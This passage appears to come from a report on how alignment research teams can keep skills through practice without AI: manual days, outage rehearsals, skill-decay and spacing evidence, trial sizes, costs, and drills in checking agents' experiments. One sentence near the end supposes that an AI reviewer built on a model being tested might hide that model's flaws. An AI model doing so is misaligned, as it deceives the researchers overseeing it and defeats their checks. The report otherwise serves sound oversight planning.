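| Ordinary work by hand | Pairs do tasks that were due anyway | Keeping skills, and noticing where AI use has become automatic | Tasks differ, so nobody can compare results between pairs or days |
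| Set exercise | Every pair gets the same planted bug or the same figure to reproduce | Learning a skill or testing it | Reveals little about how far the team's own projects depend on AI |
| Rehearsed loss of AI service | The organizer cuts off access, and the team keeps its most urgent work going | Finding and fixing dependencies | People spend the time on workarounds and may practise very little |

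The right preparation depends on the format of the day. An agent should install the software before a set exercise so that people spend their time on the bug, but not before a rehearsed outage, because the team needs to find out whether anyone can install it without the agent.

A rehearsal also needs a rule on whether people may switch to another company's models. Some developers switched to Z.AI or Qwen during a Claude outage in September 2025, according to *Developers joke about coding like cavemen as AI service suffers major outage* (2025). A rehearsal that allows switching tests whether the team has a working backup, while one that forbids it tests what people can do themselves. Either way, an alignment team may have to stop some experiments, because an outage can make the model it is studying unavailable.

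### Groups that have tried it

The best-documented team day without AI is part of *AI Play/Pause Days* at Atlassian, a workplace software company. A team uses AI as much as it can for one day, then does similar work without it for another. The team keeps its normal meetings and duties, and everyone writes a short reflection at the end of each day. Afterwards, the team holds a 15-minute discussion and chooses one to three practices to keep.

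About 120 people took part in Atlassian's own trial. On the day without AI, over 80% felt the urge to "just ask AI", and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use AI, and 89% said their team had a clearer shared understanding of when to use it. These self-reports, published by a company that sells AI tools, are decent evidence that such a day makes people aware of their habits, but Atlassian reports no measure of skill.

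People in the trial also collaborated no more without AI than with it, which weakens the argument that a shared day gets people to help one another. A team that wants that help should probably assign pairs. Atlassian credits the discussion afterwards, rather than the day itself, with changing how teams worked.

A 2026 study by Oh, Lee and colleagues, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, followed ten heavy users of AI in South Korea, mostly students, who gave up AI for four working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they wanted to use it. Several felt that asking another person for help would burden that person, but two of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

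Some people came away wanting to recover lost skills, but one computer science graduate student decided that learning to code wasn't worth the effort, reasoning that a researcher would never have to write code entirely without AI. An alignment team might reach the same conclusion about some tasks, and its review should allow for that.

There is less evidence for weekly days without AI. *No AI Fridays* (lazilyevaluated) asks software teams to turn off their AI assistants every Friday and write code by hand, though AI tools may still review it. The site lists one participant, htmx, an open-source project for building web pages, and reports no results. It is unclear whether anyone follows the rule, because lazilyevaluated claims to have imposed it as "the CEO of HTMX", a title that people in the htmx community share as a joke. *No AI Mondays* (Adamakis, 2025) describes a similar habit, but for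 one engineer rather than a team.

### What happened in real outages

Outages show what people do when they haven't agreed to go without AI. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* reports that many developers moved to tasks other than coding when Claude failed on two successive days. One explained that coding by hand might be slower. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports that during another outage, the startup founder Yuchen Jin realized he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. The 90% figure was Jin's joke, and neither report measured how much work a team lost.

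Waiting for an outage to end is often sensible. The outage of 28 April 2026, which also stopped people logging in to Claude Code, lasted 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). A two-hour rehearsal would be closer to that length than a full-day one, although a team with urgent work may want to prepare for a longer outage.

A much longer interruption came earlier, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarizes a study of developers there, whose overall output did not change significantly in the short period studied. Less experienced developers even did better. But developers still wrote most of their code themselves then, so the study is weak evidence of how a team would do if it lost its agents today.

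Frequent interruptions to AI access might even preserve skills. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), making a highly capable AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised people's long-run ability from 0.127 to 0.346. However, the simulation assumes that practice preserves skills, so its result isn't evidence for that assumption.

### Turning the review into repairs

Software companies have long caused failures on purpose. Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 article by Google's Kripa Krishnan, describes an annual exercise, lasting several days, in which Google shuts down real systems and keeps key experts and managers out of the response to see whether everyone else can cope.

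In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, over 100 people found it, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. Google could fix each fault and then test again, and the second fault would have stayed hidden if nobody had fixed the first.

Exercises can also go wrong. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test, but their procedure for undoing the change failed, and they needed about an hour to restore access by other means. Google then began requiring engineers to test the undo procedure before any exercise of that size. An alignment team should likewise check that it can restore its agents' access before revoking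 it.

For a manual day, the review could turn each entry in the log into a repair with an owner and a date. The entries might look like this:

| Where the pair got stuck | Cause | Repair | Check on the next manual day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could start the evaluation, because only an agent's instruction file gave the command | Missing documentation | Add the command to the project's guide | Another pair starts it from the guide |
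| It took three hours to find that the labels were out of order | Lack of practice | Two planted-bug drills with similar faults | The pair looks for a new fault of the same kind |
| Two people could not read 4,000 transcripts | Too much work for people | Keep using AI, and have a person check a random sample | None needed |

Delays on a day without AI can have causes other than skill decay, and it helps to tell them apart. In a piece about the Claude outage of 2 June, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests that if developers' speed halves when an assistant fails, the fault may lie in the company's documentation and onboarding, which more coding practice wouldn't fix.

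DiRT has a useful rule for work that a team already knows it can't do. A service's owners can skip a test by declaring in advance that the service would fail it, but not by declaring that it would pass. The pair with the 4,000 transcripts could likewise record the problem beforehand and spend the day on something else.

### Reluctance, postponement and secret use

The best evidence on whether people will do real work without AI comes from a METR experiment that had problems. In early 2025, METR had found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. From August, it tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted over 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

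METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done by hand. Others declined to take part, though METR doesn't say how many. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing.

METR did repeat its study, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* says it couldn't because developers refused to take part. METR thinks such refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks. The results leaned towards AI now saving time, but METR considers them unreliable because the missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most.

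A manual day would have the same problem if people chose their own tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A team whose members did this would learn little about how much it depends on AI. Drawing tasks at random should help, as long as someone cuts the 20-hour ones down to a piece that fits in a day. METR expects shorter, more intense experiments to get better compliance, which is some reason to prefer a single day to a week. METR's developers were free to leave, so salaried researchers may behave differently.

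People can also accept a task and put it off. In the study by Oh and colleagues, one participant admitted postponing work until the four days were over, and another wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due. Some participants lowered their standards instead. The lead can catch postponement by checking the four tasks two days later. If an agent finished three of them the morning after the team day, the team mostly put off the hard work.

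Secret use is harder to catch, and explicit warnings didn't stop it in Shen and Tamkin's pilot study. Blocking AI sites in the browser prevents absent-minded use but not deliberate cheating. Oh and colleagues offered to do this for anyone who found it hard to abstain. Atlassian tells people that slips are fine and asks them to record any. This is probably better for a manual day, because a slip shows where someone needed help. It wouldn't work for a set exercise used as a test, where one hidden AI answer makes the score meaningless.

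Finally, the day can become a ritual if pairs get no feedback on their code. A pair that never learns its new data loader leaks correct answers into training has practised making that mistake. Somebody should check the day's code against a known result, or have an agent review it the next morning, and show the pair the results.

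## How often to practise and how to measure the effect

How soon a team should repeat a day without AI depends on how quickly people lose the skills involved and how quickly they regain them. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and took a test days, months or years later.

### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 such results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces their figures for skill loss in standard deviations, like Cohen's d. People had lost nothing on the day they finished training, about 0.65 after one to three months, 1.0 after six months to a year, and roughly 1.3 after more than a year.

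The decline was less smooth than those figures suggest. People who took the test within a week had already lost about 1.0, more than those who waited one to three months. This is probably because the studies used different tasks, and some had people memorize nonsense syllables, which are quickly forgotten. Only three results covered more than a year.

Tatel's own analysis, later published with Phillip Ackerman as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 sources but includes only skills that involve movement, such as resuscitating a patient. Correctness fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for correctness and 13 months for speed.

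| Time without use | Predicted loss of correctness | Newly trained people whom the average person would still beat | Predicted loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 32% | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 24% | 0.52 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 12% | 0.90 |
| 24 months | 2.12 | 2% | 1.66 |

The last row is the least reliable because few studies waited longer than a year. How long a skill went unused explained only about 14% of the variation in lost correctness and 5% of the variation in lost speed, so the kind of task and the way researchers tested it matter a lot.

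In 1998, Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also found more decay on mentally demanding tasks, but only modest decay on complex ones. In Tatel's analysis, people kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones. Results differ for tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, which people forgot less in Arthur's analysis and more in the later meta-analysis. Checking an experiment is mentally demanding, which suggests fast decay, but also complex and realistic, which suggests slow decay.

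Most people in these studies had only recently learned the skill. A researcher with ten years of programming experience may lose it more slowly, and someone who reads agents' code every day is still using it to some extent. Even occasional use seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, people who had a few chances to perform the skill, or who only took an earlier test, lost less accuracy each month. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, which is most of the usual monthly loss. There was no clear benefit to speed. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, but this is the most direct support for occasional practice.

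### Relearning is quick

People usually recover a skill much faster than they first learned it. In an early experiment that Tatel describes, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained over 11 days. His experiments and others of the time showed that relearning took less time than learning.

*Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets* (Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues, 2022) analysed five years of results from about 39,000 people on two online brain-training games. In their first round after 100 days away, players had lost about 20% of their earlier improvement, and after 400 days about 50%. They were almost back to their old level by the second round, even though a round lasts a minute or less.

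Kumar and colleagues think that these players had kept the skill but lost their readiness to use it, which includes remembering which key does what. A researcher who returns to a training library after six months may likewise spend the first half-hour recalling function names and then debug almost as well as before. Research skills are far more complicated than these games, so they will probably take longer than a minute to return.

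Short refreshers make sense because people relearn skills quickly, with most of the recovery coming early in a session. An hour or two on one faulty script is probably a better use of time than a whole day of practice.

It also weakens the case for regular practice. Someone who will have a week's notice before they need to write a training loop by hand can relearn it then. Regular practice matters more for skills that people need without warning. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the first few compressions may decide whether the patient survives. Noticing that an agent's result is too good to be true is similar, because a researcher who doesn't notice has no reason to relearn the skill.

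### Choosing the gap between sessions

People remember more if they spread the same amount of study over separate sessions, and the best gap depends on how long they need to remember the material. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food. Participants reviewed the facts after a gap of 0 to 105 days, then took a final test 7 to 350 days after the review.

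| Time from review to final test | Best gap before the review | Gap as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% |

For a test about a year away, Cepeda and colleagues put the best gap at 5% to 10% of the delay:

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 days
365 × 0.10 ≈ 37 days

A researcher who learns to detect leaked answers on 1 March, and wants to still be able to do it a year after the second session, should therefore have that session between about 19 March and 7 April. Waiting too long harms recall much less than reviewing too soon, so someone who can't decide should choose the later date. On the 350-day test, people who reviewed the facts after the best gap recalled 77% more than those who reviewed them immediately.

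These intervals come from studies of much simpler material than research, so any interval for research skills is an estimate. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments, all on recalling verbal material. The 2008 experiment had only two study sessions and tested facts that people either remember or don't.

For a skill someone is still learning, a short session about once a month is a sensible starting estimate. If their first attempt in each session stays as good as before, they can lengthen the gap to two months and then to three or four. An experienced researcher could start at three months. The first attempt is a better measure than the second, because a good second attempt may only show that the person relearned the skill during the session. One bad session isn't a reason to change the schedule, since the script may have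 been harder.

### A test the team can give itself

To find out whether practice works, a team needs a test that its members take without AI before they start practising. If the team wants to get better at finding faults in experiments, the test could have six short scripts like those in the planted-bug drills, two of them without a bug, and allow 15 minutes for each.

The later test needs new scripts. It is hard to judge in advance whether they are as difficult as the first set, so half the team should take version A first and version B later, and the other half the reverse. If B is easier, the advantage cancels out across the team.

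The marker shouldn't know who practised. Someone else can remove names and dates, mix the answers from both tests and hand them over with a marking scheme the team wrote beforehand. This matters most for predictions of what a fix would do, because a marker who hopes practice works could easily mark a vague one too generously.

The team also needs a comparison group that takes both tests without practising in between, because people get better at tests just by taking them. According to *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity*, this advantage may take seven years or more to disappear from adults' cognitive test scores. The comparison group can start practising after the second test, so that nobody misses out.

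Taking a test is retrieval practice, and *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* argues that the regular tests some doctors now take throughout their careers can help them learn as well as assess them. Regular testing is therefore good for a team that mainly wants to keep its skills, but it makes the benefit of extra practice harder to detect, because the tests also improve the comparison group.

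### Speed, correctness and confidence

A single score can be hard to interpret because people who slow down tend to make fewer mistakes. A researcher who takes twice as long after six months of working with agents and finds just as many faults may have lost skill, or may just be more careful. Across the studies in Tatel's analysis that measured both, changes in speed and changes in correctness were only weakly related (r = 0.16). The simplest solution is to fix the time, tell everyone whether speed counts, and score correctness. A team that cares about speed should report it separately.

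Confidence needs to be measured separately because it can rise without any change in skill, which is the problem with ARENA's ratings. The researcher can give a probability that each judgment is right, and the team can use these to calculate a Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose two people each judge six of eight scripts correctly. One is 75% confident in each judgment and scores 0.19, while the other is 95% confident and scores 0.23. They are equally good at judging scripts, but the second person is more likely to publish a faulty result without asking anyone to check it.

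### Errors in real experiments

Someone can improve at the exercise without improving at their job. Even good hiring tests predict job performance only moderately, so the team should also measure an outcome outside the exercise, such as how many errors its members find in experiments that agents wrote for real projects.

A raw count is misleading. If agents make fewer mistakes in June than in January, researchers will find fewer in June however good they are. One way round this is to have two people review the same experiments separately. If one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is:

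total errors ≈ (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

By this estimate, the first reviewer found about 60% of the errors and the second about 50%. The true total is probably higher than estimated, because the method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, while reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. The team can also plant known faults in copies of real experiments, as long as everyone has agreed to it and nobody can mistake the copies for real results. With either method, the team should count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every error by objecting to everything.

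### How many people a trial needs

Suppose practice raises scores by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), somewhat less than the gap between Shen and Tamkin's two groups. If half the people practise and half don't, the number needed in each group is roughly:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 63

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). An exact calculation gives 64 people per group, or 128 altogether. That may be too few. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) recommends planning for d = 0.4, which is closer to the average in psychology and takes 100 people per group.

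A trial can be much smaller if each person takes a test under both conditions, because a strong researcher will tend to score well in both and the comparison removes that difference. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the formula:

people = total for two groups × (1 − correlation) / 2

If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.7, the formula gives 128 × (1 − 0.7) / 2 ≈ 19 people. An exact calculation gives about 21, because the formula ignores a small difference between the two statistical tests, as *Chapter 4 Repeated Measures ANOVA* notes.

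The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and real correlations are often lower. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, cites a study whose participants took the same test four times. The average correlation between earlier and later scores was only 0.3. With that correlation, the trial needs about 45 people instead of 19.

Longer tests help. If scores on any two scripts correlate at 0.3, then the expected correlation between two tests of six scripts each is:

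(6 × 0.3) / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72

So six short scripts may be enough to get the correlation the smaller trial needs, but they should be varied. Simulations from the University of Geneva (2026) show that averaging several tasks adds the most power when people's scores on them correlate weakly, because nearly identical tasks mostly repeat the same information.

### Carry-over between conditions

The 19-person trial has a serious weakness as a test of whether practice works. Each person would spend, say, three months with practice and three without, in either order. But people who practise first will still remember some of what they learned after they stop.

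Tatel's figures suggest that people keep about 68% of their gain in correctness after three months. If practice adds 0.5 standard deviations, someone who practises first scores 0.50 above their starting level at the end of the practice period and 0.34 above it at the end of the period without practice, a difference of only 0.16. For someone who practises second, the difference is the full 0.50. The average is 0.33, so the trial would underestimate the benefit by a third and would need about 44 people to detect it. Waiting for the skill to fade between periods would take more than a year, and few researchers would agree to let their skills decline.

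A better solution is to randomize which skill each person practises instead of randomizing periods. Half the team practises finding leaked answers, the other half practises finding errors in loss functions, and everyone then takes a test on both skills. Each person's unpractised skill serves as the comparison.

*Spaced education in medical residents* describes a similar trial, which compared doctors' answers on topics they had received email reminders about with their answers on topics they hadn't. Interns, the most junior doctors, gave about 17% fewer wrong answers on the topics with reminders, but there was no clear benefit for more senior doctors. For researchers, the two skills should be as different as possible, because if practising one also improves the other, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

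Carry-over is less of a problem for questions about a single session, such as whether people find more faults when they read a script before or after seeing an agent's review. One script is unlikely to change anyone's skill much, so each person could read some scripts each way, in random order. The 19-person calculation suits this kind of question well.

### What one team can learn alone

A team of eight can learn what its members can do now. If all eight miss the same leaked answers, the team knows without a comparison group that it has a problem and what to practise next. It can also notice a sharp drop in performance, such as when a researcher who found five out of six faults last year finds one today.

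A trial with eight people can't reliably measure the benefit of practice. Even with no carry-over and a correlation of 0.7, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. The 95% interval would extend about 0.65 either way, so a measured benefit of 0.5 would be compatible with slight harm or a very large benefit. A statistically significant result would have to be larger than about 0.65, so it would overstate a true effect of 0.5.

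A small trial is also of little use for deciding whether a larger one is worthwhile. Brysbaert shows this with studies comparing the vocabularies of older and younger adults. The older adults generally knew more words, but studies with about 20 participants gave effect sizes from d = −1.5 to d = 2.5.

Several teams could pool their results if they agreed on the same tests, marking scheme and assistance rule. Three teams of eight would be enough in the best case, but six teams would be needed if the scores correlated at only 0.3. Comparing separate groups would take 16 teams. Finding the best interval between sessions would be even harder, because each interval needs its own group. Cepeda and colleagues used 26 combinations of gap and delay even to study memory for trivia.

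## How an organization could adopt unassisted practice

Few organizations will be able to measure the benefit of unassisted practice precisely, so they have to choose a scheme on incomplete evidence. They therefore have good reason to start with one that requires few resources and to set a date for reviewing it.

### What staff say they do now

The fullest account of AI use inside an AI company is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, and 55% said they used it for debugging every day. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

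Some people Anthropic interviewed feared losing skills they no longer practised. One worried more about being able to use AI safely than about being able to work without it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of it may erode. Some engineers therefore practise without AI. One occasionally solves a problem alone to stay sharp, even when sure that Claude could do it. Anthropic doesn't say how many people do this, and the practice it describes is a personal habit rather than a company scheme.

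Other engineers weren't worried. One admitted that their skills were fading but said they no longer needed them and could get them back. Research on relearning partly supports the claim that they could get them back.

The answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic also interviewed the first 53 people who replied, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Claude has taken over much more of the coding since then.

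Later surveys covered people outside Anthropic. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of software practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge, though according to the study, such answers don't establish a measurable change in ability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), describes a study in which Anthropic surveyed 624 Claude users in March 2026 and again in September. Their average sense of competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12, but the drop was unrelated to how much they used Claude. In interviews, 25% of people aged 18 to 24 said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those over 45. The skill named most often was writing code line by line.

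These are all feelings about skill, which may differ from skill itself. They are still useful for deciding whom to ask first.

### Choosing the skills, the people and the format

An organization could begin by listing the judgments that nobody would double-check. For example, if a team relies on one researcher to decide whether to believe an agent's monitoring result, that researcher's ability to find faults in such results is worth testing.

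The right skills to practise are harder to infer from what people have stopped doing. For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate the same activities with and without AI. They reported that with AI they broke down problems less, used a debugger less, searched documentation less and talked less with colleagues about technical matters. The differences were larger among people with at least five years' experience. Some of these losses probably don't matter. A researcher can do without stepping through code line by line, but still needs to break an experiment into parts that they can check separately.

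In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026), an engineer who works on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a more modern list of skills to practise: decision making, specifying, steering and verifying. He also warns that people early in their careers may get plausible code faster than they develop the ability to judge it.

The format follows from the worry:

| Worry | Who should practise | Format | Starting frequency |
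|---|---|---|---|
| Newer staff approve results they can't check | People who began when agents already wrote the code | Planted bugs, and sometimes a small replication | Monthly |
| Senior staff no longer read code closely | People who sign off on experiments | An unaided audit of a script from their own project | Every three months |
| Everyone's designs start from the same AI suggestions | People who choose experiments | A one-page design before consulting AI | At the start of each project |
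| Nobody knows how to run the project without an agent | The whole team | A manual day | Once a year |

People who don't run or judge experiments have no need to take part.

### What the time costs

A full-time researcher works about 160 hours a month, so a half-day takes 2.5% of their time, a full day takes 5%, and one day a week takes 20%. The loss of output is smaller if they do useful work during the session:

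output lost = share of time × (1 − 1 / value of work with AI relative to work without it)

In a survey by METR (2026), respondents put that relative value at a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure. The table uses both figures.

| Practice | Share of time | Output lost at 1.4 | Output lost at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-day a month | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.25% |
| A day a month | 5% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
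| A day a week | 20% | 5.7% | 10% |

METR suspects that people overestimate the value of AI, because its own staff, who know about past overestimates, gave the lowest estimates of any group. A set exercise, such as finding a planted bug, takes up all the time allotted to practice and produces no other work.

Unassisted practice may also be more disruptive at a company where each person runs many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August 2026. The ratio in its research organization was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for people. A researcher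 who practices for a whole day may therefore hold up a lot of work, while a two-hour session between check-ins holds up much less.

A rough break-even calculation can help an organization decide how much time to set aside for practice. A half-day of set exercises each month takes 48 hours a year. If a faulty experiment wastes two weeks of one person's time, or 80 hours, practice has to prevent 0.6 such mistakes per person per year to save as much time as it takes. One day a week takes 384 hours a year and would have to prevent 4.8 mistakes. No study shows that practice prevents even 0.6 mistakes a year, but preventing 4.8 is implausible for most researchers. A single mistake could waste far more than 80 hours if other teams rely on the result, so the case for practice is strongest where one person's judgment affects many projects.

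### Voluntary or required

Public schemes for going without AI take far more time than this. Erik Onarheim's *No Sloptober* (2026) challenged people to give up all tools based on language models for all of October, at home and at work. Participation is voluntary, and Onarheim invites people to write about what they learned, but the site has no results. *No AI Fridays* is an appeal to employers for one day a week without AI.

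A voluntary scheme may miss the people who most need it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) cites research showing that repeating a task with AI gave people a false sense of having practised it, and that people played down their own skill decay. Busy staff will also drop anything optional before a deadline.

People may try to avoid compulsory practice, just as some of METR's developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A reasonable compromise is to require people who approve agents' experiments to set aside time for practice, but let them choose the exercise. The manager should remove an equal amount of work from the plan so that the practice doesn't become unpaid overtime.

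Practice sessions mostly don't need monitoring. Asking people to note any time they used AI is enough, and screen recording would make the sessions feel like an exam. If the organization uses a score to decide who may approve high-stakes experiments, the exercise needs supervision, and staff should know beforehand that it is a test.

Some people need exemptions. A researcher with a hand injury may dictate code through an AI tool, and a blind researcher may rely on AI descriptions of graphs. The rule can allow tools that transcribe, read aloud or describe, but not tools that diagnose the fault. If one tool does both, the person should keep it and do a different exercise. They should be able to arrange this without explaining a disability to the team. Urgent work is also a good reason to miss a session, but the manager should set a new date right away.

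Unassisted practice could hurt a researcher's chances of promotion. The median person in METR's survey said AI made them three times as fast, so a day of hand coding could look like less than three hours' work. Managers should leave practice hours out of any measure of output or AI use, and only the researcher and whoever gives feedback should see the scores. Amazon offers some precedent for separating performance from AI use. Kobie reports that the company told staff that its most prolific engineers show that AI use doesn't define their output.

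### Feedback and a date to stop

Whoever gives feedback needs to know the right answer and have time to explain it. In a debugging exercise, the person who planted the bug is usually the best choice, even if they are junior. In a replication, participants can first check their result against the published figure and then get an AI review.

The organization should decide in advance what would end the scheme. Six months is long enough for six monthly sessions and costs 24 hours per person. Good reasons to stop include:

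- The researcher no longer makes any decision that uses the skill.
- Their first attempts stay good after long gaps, so an occasional check is enough.
- An AI reviewer reliably finds every fault they find, including faults in experiments written by a different model.
- People keep postponing the sessions, even after the manager has made room for them.

A popular scheme can fail all of these tests, so enjoying the sessions is a poor reason to keep paying for them.

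### The case against practising

There is no point in practising to compete with agents at writing code. BlueDot Impact tells newcomers that language models will code faster than they can for the rest of their lives, however much they practise, and this is very probably right. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, engineers at Anthropic deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than people's code.

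The argument for unassisted practice is weaker for checking AI work. Osmani thinks people find it harder to stay alert as obvious errors become rarer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”* (2026). They might read an agent's first report closely, skim the second and look only at the outline of the third. But practising without AI may do little to keep them alert, and AI reviewers may become much better than people at finding faults.

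Alignment research has a special reason to keep some human reviewers. When researchers test whether they can trust a model, an AI reviewer built on the same model may share its flaws or, in the worst case, hide them. But a few skilled people may be enough to do this reviewing, which weakens the case for training everyone.

Time is also short, and someone who expects AI to take over most alignment research within two years may reasonably want to spend every hour on research now. People's attention is already scarce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Unused skills return quickly, which strengthens this objection for every skill except noticing a suspicious result. For an experienced researcher with urgent work, that exception justifies at most a couple of hours of practice a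 month.

Unassisted practice may train the wrong skills. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a session was a verified success if the person achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached this standard 34% of the time and others 29%. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Across all sessions, novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, while people with intermediate or better knowledge succeeded 28% to 33% of the time. The programmer Simon Willison similarly thinks that people with substantial coding experience can direct agents well even if that experience is "a few years stale" (Willison, 2026).

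These figures are correlations, and a model judged both the person's expertise and the outcome. They are also inconclusive for research, because an experiment with leaked answers could pass its tests, satisfy its user and be counted as a success. Knowing how experiments go wrong is part of an alignment researcher's knowledge of the task. Still, if most of the benefit comes from reaching an intermediate level, an organization should use its practice time to train newcomers rather than to keep experts fluent.

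*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* makes a related objection from within the field, arguing that alignment researchers mainly lack skills that ARENA's exercises don't teach, such as coding with language models, designing experiments and setting up infrastructure. In a reply, someone who has worked on ARBOx, a related two-week course, said much of its value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. ARBOx participants also rated its help with technical skills at 9.15 out of 10. This is encouraging, but nobody has compared such a course with spending the same time on research.

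### Drills in checking AI work

The closest alternative to unassisted practice is to train researchers directly to check agents' work. In this drill, a researcher gets an agent's experiment plan, code, logs and conclusion, and decides whether to trust the result. Some experiments are sound and others contain a planted fault. The researcher may use AI, as they would at work. A colleague then explains the answer.

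This is closer to the job than writing a training loop by hand. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed engineers over time and found that their effort shifted from creating code towards verifying it. It describes knowing when to accept AI output as an important skill that transfers between tools.

Osmani's *Cognitive Surrender* reports a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which 1,372 participants accepted wrong AI answers 73% of the time. In a drill, people quickly learn when they have accepted a wrong answer, whereas in real research they might not find out for months, if ever.

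| | Unassisted practice | Drills in checking AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to daily work | Low where agents write the code | High |
| Value to newcomers | They have to find and fix errors themselves | They may let the AI reviewer do the diagnosis |
| Preparation | Little for a published result, more for planted bugs | Realistic faults, plus sound experiments that someone has checked carefully |
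| How quickly it dates | Slowly | Quickly, because each new model makes different mistakes |
| Tests on alignment researchers | None | None |

The drill has to measure what the researcher adds to an AI reviewer's work. Suppose four of ten experiments are faulty and the reviewer, working alone, finds three of them. If the researcher and the reviewer together also find three, the researcher has added nothing. If they find all four without rejecting a sound experiment, the researcher has added something, although finding one more could be luck.

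Checking drills are probably the better use of experienced researchers' time. Newcomers should probably start with unassisted debugging, as Anthropic's trial of developers suggests. A single session can include both if the researcher writes a verdict without AI, then consults a reviewer and decides whether to revise it. The study of health claims leaves uncertain whether people learn more in this order.

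An organization could also build learning into ordinary work. *Agents That Teach* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed minimum amounts of unaided practice in aviation and medicine. For programmers, it suggests a separate teaching agent that steps in only when it has something useful to explain. This would take less time than a scheduled session, but it would not show whether people could manage without the agent.

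### Three plans

These plans are illustrations built from the evidence, and nobody has tested them. All of them use a six-month trial.

| | Independent researcher | Twelve-person non-profit | Team of ten in a large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main skill | Debugging experiments | Finding faults, and running projects without agents | Judging agents' experiments |
| Annual share of time | 2.5% | 1.7% of all staff time | 2.2% |
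| Required? | No, but a partner expects the work | Yes for research staff, with a choice of exercise | Yes for people who approve results |
| Feedback | Partner or published figure | Senior colleagues | Colleagues, then an AI reviewer |

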